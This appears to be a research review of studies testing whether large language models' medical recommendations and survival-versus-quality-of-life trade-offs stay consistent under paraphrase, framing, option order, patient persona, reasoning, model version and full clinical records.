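Chandak and colleagues tested VALUEPRISM's cases for repeatability, invariance and responsiveness, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They separated each case into plain facts and the phrases that express the ethical conflict, such as a sentence about what the patient wants, then reworded these phrases one at a time. The mildest rewording changed about 20 per cent of the words, and the strongest aimed to change all of them. Each model answered every version ten times. The *flip rate* is the share of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the original case.

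When the models saw the original cases again, 3 per cent of their answers flipped. The rate stayed below 9 per cent at all five strengths of paraphrase, with no significant difference between the paraphrases and the rerun. When the researchers reversed the phrases, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other, the rate rose to 23 per cent.

The jump to 23 per cent is good evidence that the models respond more to the content of a case than to its wording. It is harder to say whether 23 per cent is high enough, because a reversal does not always change the right answer. If a model recommended surgery against the patient's wishes, and the patient now wants surgery, the case for surgery is even stronger.

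Suppose the original phrases supported the model's recommendation in half of the tests. Reversing the phrase gave the model a reason to change its answer only in those tests, so an overall rate of 23 per cent would mean that it changed its answer in about 46 per cent of them. Even in those tests, other facts in the case might outweigh the reversed phrase. Doctors could answer the reversed cases for comparison. If they changed their answers 60 per cent of the time, the models would look rather unresponsive.

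When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose and retested ten of the 12 models, about 99 per cent of answers still recommended one of the two options, so the instruction doesn't explain the models' firmness either. The cases probably contributed to it, because they list only two options, make it difficult to postpone the decision, and state what the patient or family wants. A patient who asks an open question without mentioning priorities might get a less definite reply.

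Technical language seems to make little difference. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) compared technical and plain versions of questions about whether treatments work, using terms such as "adjuvant radiotherapy" and "treatment after surgery". Framing the questions reduced the agreement between answers from 76.1 to 71.5 per cent in technical language and from 75.5 to 71.9 per cent in plain language. The questions were factual, so the small drop concerns what models believe about treatments rather than how they value the outcomes.

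### Survival rates and death rates

Some rewordings keep every fact but change which outcome the reader notices. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982) asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. As in the 1978 interviews, surgery offered better long-term survival but carried an immediate risk of death. Some respondents read how many people would survive each treatment and others read how many would die. Those who read about deaths chose surgery less often, even though the figures were equivalent. The difference between a 10 per cent immediate risk of dying and no immediate risk seems to weigh more heavily than the difference between 90 and 100 per cent survival.

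In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) gave GPT-4 a similar lung cancer case and prompted it to answer as 500 different clinicians. GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75 per cent of answers when the case gave survival figures and in 12 per cent when it gave mortality figures, according to Petrova (2025) in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. Earlier studies of doctors found a gap of 34 percentage points, about half as large. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro did not show this effect.

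Both models are old, and the case tests a trade-off between an immediate risk of death and later survival, not between survival and quality of life. It is still relevant because a standard gamble also includes an immediate risk of death. A researcher who described the gamble as a 35 per cent chance of dying could get a different quality weight from one who described it as a 65 per cent chance of full health.

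Warning a model about cognitive biases did little to reduce them. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (2025), Wang and Redelmeier added a sentence asking a GPT model to keep such biases in mind. Its answers became 50 per cent longer and discussed biases over 100 times as often, but the overall bias fell by only 6.9 per cent.

A larger test with newer models found that the wording often changed how committed a recommendation was, but almost never reversed it. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and legal rights. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain when asked whether to take some action, such as starting a treatment. Each scenario gave either the chance of a good outcome or the chance of not getting it.

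The answer changed in 32.4 per cent of the comparisons, but it switched between yes and no in only 0.63 per cent. The most common change was from uncertain, when the question gave the chance of success, to no, when it gave the chance of failure. The next most common was from yes to uncertain. Together these made up about 92 per cent of the changes, so when the answer changed, describing a treatment by its failure rate usually made the answer less favourable to the treatment.

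Random variation explains little of this. In a smaller follow-up with three models, repeated answers to the same wording disagreed about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for answers to different wordings. The framing effect also looks much larger than the effect of paraphrasing in VALUEPRISM, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. The models in VALUEPRISM had to choose one of two options, so a model's recommendation could weaken without changing its answer.

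Giving both probabilities, for example that 80 patients in 100 will survive and 20 will die, reduced the changes in the follow-up from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent, about the same as the disagreement between repeats. An instruction to work out the missing probability and ignore the framing reduced them only to 22.8 per cent. Anyone using a time trade-off or standard gamble on a model should therefore state both probabilities in the vignette. Zhang and colleagues showed that the resulting advice was more consistent, but didn't show that it was better.

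Framing can also affect choices between groups of patients. In one problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and a programme can either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) gave it to more than 2,000 people, who favoured the gamble more when the wording emphasised deaths. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested six models on this problem and on similar ones about money, equipment and forest. The models chose the certain option between 27 and 79 percentage points less often when the wording emphasised losses.

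The researchers also let the models read up to four cards of extra information about the options. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so GPT-4.1's gap may have shrunk because the cards gave it new reasons to avoid the gamble, not because it became less sensitive to the wording. All six models answered without reasoning first.

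The wording of a question may affect a model even when its choice stays the same. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that reports a probability for each option. In one task, all 1,000 answers favoured the certain option under both wordings, but emphasising losses lowered the probability Jev gave the risky option by about 7 or 14 percentage points, depending on which option came first. A shift of that size could change the choice if the two options were closer in probability.

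### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Models may also favour inaction whatever its consequences for the patient. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did. A second study with 490 people confirmed this and found that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", a tendency people did not show. Rephrasing the question could therefore change a model's decision even when the physical action stayed the same.

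The dilemmas covered everyday moral problems as well as self-interest against the common good, so they don't measure how strong these tendencies are in medicine. But we can work out which way each would push a decision about a ventilator:

| Question | Favouring inaction leads to | Favouring "no" leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Should the doctors switch off the ventilator? | Continuing | Continuing |
| Should the doctors keep the ventilator on? | Continuing | Stopping |
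| Should the doctors put the patient on a ventilator? | Not starting | Not starting |
| Should the doctors leave the patient off a ventilator? | Not starting | Starting |

A model biased towards inaction would keep a patient on a ventilator if they were already on one, but would not start ventilation if they weren't, so this bias differs from a preference for survival or comfort. Its effect also depends on what counts as doing nothing, because a ventilator runs until someone switches it off, while chemotherapy stops unless someone gives the next dose. The model might therefore continue one patient's ventilation and stop another's chemotherapy, even if both had the same prognosis and quality of life.

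A researcher can detect a bias towards "no" by asking a question in two opposite forms. For example, a model might answer "no" 60 per cent of the time when asked whether to keep a ventilator on, and 70 per cent of the time when asked whether to switch it off. Without the bias, these figures should add up to 100 per cent, because refusing to keep the ventilator on means switching it off. The model appears to favour keeping it on 40 per cent of the time in the first form and 70 per cent in the second. If the bias affects both forms equally, the average of 55 per cent is a better estimate than either figure alone.

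The audit by Mitsuyama and colleagues used only one form of each question. All five models answered "yes" less than half the time, and a general tendency to answer "no" could account for some of that.

To distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for survival, a researcher needs some cases in which doing nothing prolongs life and others in which it shortens life, with the same years and health at stake. If the model prefers the longer life in one set and the shorter life in the other, how it trades years of life against health depends on which outcome requires action.

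### Order, role and language

The presentation of the options can matter as much as the wording of the case. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that merely relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral choices. They concluded that earlier comparisons between models' and people's moral judgements no longer held.

A habit of picking the first option can look like consistency, because a model that always did so would give the same answer in all ten repeats of a case. VALUEPRISM randomised the order of the two options when each case was built, so such a habit shouldn't favour any of the four principles across the benchmark.

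The order of the facts matters too. In Wang and Redelmeier's 2024 experiment, GPT-4 always mentioned a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis when the case began with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26 per cent of the time when it began with the patient's history of lung disease. A model that overlooks a diagnosis will also misjudge the prognosis, so the order of the facts could alter its recommendation about survival even if its values stayed the same.

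In that experiment, the model played 500 imaginary clinicians who varied in specialty, experience, gender and location, but none of these characteristics significantly affected the biases. Writing the prompt in the patient's voice had a larger effect. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested three models on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a weak spot in an artery that doctors can treat or simply monitor. Every model committed to a recommendation in every case when the prompt described the patient in the third person, but Claude declined to commit in 13 cases when the patient spoke in the first person and was anxious about treatment. All three models were also less likely to recommend open surgery to clip the aneurysm in first-person cases.

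This isn't necessarily a fault, because anxiety about treatment is relevant to a preference-sensitive decision, and leaving the decision open may be the best reply to a patient. Changing the question from the third person to the first is a cleaner test of whether the trade-off stays the same when the patient expresses no feelings. The closest evidence for relatives is the growth hormone case in which Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 write as the boy's parents, but their prompt specified which side to take.

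There is less evidence about language. VALUEPRISM's cases are all in English. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compares English, Hebrew and Russian, but does not study quality weights. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's forced choices between outcomes were similar in seven languages, which is mildly reassuring. A direct test would put the same time trade-offs to a model in several languages, with careful translation, because a slightly milder word for "severe pain" would describe a less severe condition and could justify a different weight.

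### Reasoning and model version

Reasoning before answering removes some framing effects. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models choices between money gambles. The order of the options and whether the prompt described gains or losses strongly affected conversational models but barely affected reasoning models. A comparison of related open models suggested that this difference came mostly from training in mathematical reasoning.

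A model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble about money, and the reasoning models mostly chose the option with the higher average. Medical decisions often have no such calculable answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the reasoning models whose choices stayed steady in the gambling study, but Zhang and colleagues found that its medical advice changed with the framing in about a third of comparisons. GPT-5, another reasoning model, did much the same. Reasoning may therefore help a model identify equivalent descriptions without determining how much certainty a treatment recommendation requires.

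Reasoning can also change the trade-off. GPT-5.4 valued longevity more highly relative to income when it reasoned about the life stories, and the defaults in emergency triage shifted with the level of reasoning. An exchange rate measured at one level of reasoning may not apply at another.

A new version of a model can also change the result. Chandak and colleagues repeated their test in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.2. The usual recommendation changed in six of the 50 cases. Beneficence still had the most weight, but the weight on autonomy rose from 6.1 to 12.0 per cent and the weight on justice fell from 14.2 to 5.9 per cent. GPT-5.2 had been an outlier compared with the doctors, but GPT-5.6 Sol fell just inside their range. A hospital that had checked GPT-5.2 would need to check GPT-5.6 Sol before relying on it.

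### Full records instead of short cases

Vignettes are short and contain mostly relevant facts, while real medical records are long and repetitive. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters, using the records of 80 patients with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of one of the heart's valves. A team of heart specialists had recommended open surgery for 24 of them and a new valve inserted through a catheter for the other 56. The models had to choose between the same two treatments based on either the original reports or a summary that doctors had written from a template, with or without an outline of the clinical guidelines.

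The researchers measured agreement with the specialists using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A model that recommended the catheter for everyone would agree with the specialists on 70 per cent of patients but have a kappa of zero. The models' kappas ranged from −0.47 to 0.22 with the original reports, and from −0.02 to 0.63 with summaries and the guideline outline.

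DeepSeek-R1 improved from 0.22 to 0.40 when it got the guidelines along with the full reports, but most models barely improved until they got the summaries. Nearly all the models recommended the catheter too often when they read the original reports. In one case, Google's PaLM 2 recommended it for a 56-year-old man because of severe frailty and previous heart surgery, neither of which he had.

PaLM 2 invented a reason to avoid surgery, and errors like this are about facts rather than values. Someone who saw only the recommendation might wrongly conclude that the model was willing to accept a less established long-term result to spare the patient a major operation. The study measured agreement with guidelines and specialists, so it can't show how the models traded survival against quality of life. It does show that a model can give a different recommendation for the same patient depending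 on whether it reads a summary or the full record.

The summaries also made the decision easier by listing the facts the guidelines base it on. A patient who pastes in a discharge letter usually won't have such a summary. The study used German reports and models that are now out of date, so newer models may do better. Anyone measuring an exchange rate with short vignettes should still repeat some of the questions inside full records, and ask the model what prognosis the record states to check that it has read the record correctly.

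### Testing whether the exchange rate holds

A model's exchange rate can change without flipping any of the recommendations a test counts. Suppose that, when the alternative is ten years in severe pain, a model's switch point lies between six and seven healthy years, but an irrelevant change in wording moves it to between four and five. The quality weight for severe pain has fallen by about 0.2. A test that offered only three or nine healthy years would find no flips, because both switch points lie between those durations.

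A better test would measure the switch point under each condition and how far it moves between conditions. It could use five health states, three durations for each, ten lengths of healthy life, two wordings and both orders of the options, which makes 600 questions. Asking a model each question ten times would produce 6,000 answers, as many as VALUEPRISM collected from its 12 models. Smaller sets of questions could then vary the role, language, level of reasoning and length of the record.

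The test would also need some relevant changes with a known effect, such as adding a patient's statement of how many years they would give up to avoid the pain. It would include a few dominated options and some sets of three treatments to check whether the model's choices are consistent with each other.

No published study seems to have tested whether a model's trade-off between survival and quality of life stays the same when the question changes. VALUEPRISM tested repetition, paraphrases and reversals, but it didn't vary years of life, and it excluded cases in which one option was better on every principle. The framing studies changed how prompts described outcomes, but they didn't measure the point at which a model switches between preferring a longer life and preferring a better one. Abdel Haq and colleagues came closest, because they varied the age at death and compared direct answers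 with reasoned ones. But their formula fitted a single ratio between longevity and income to all the stories, so it couldn't detect whether GPT-5.4 traded the two differently for short and long lives.
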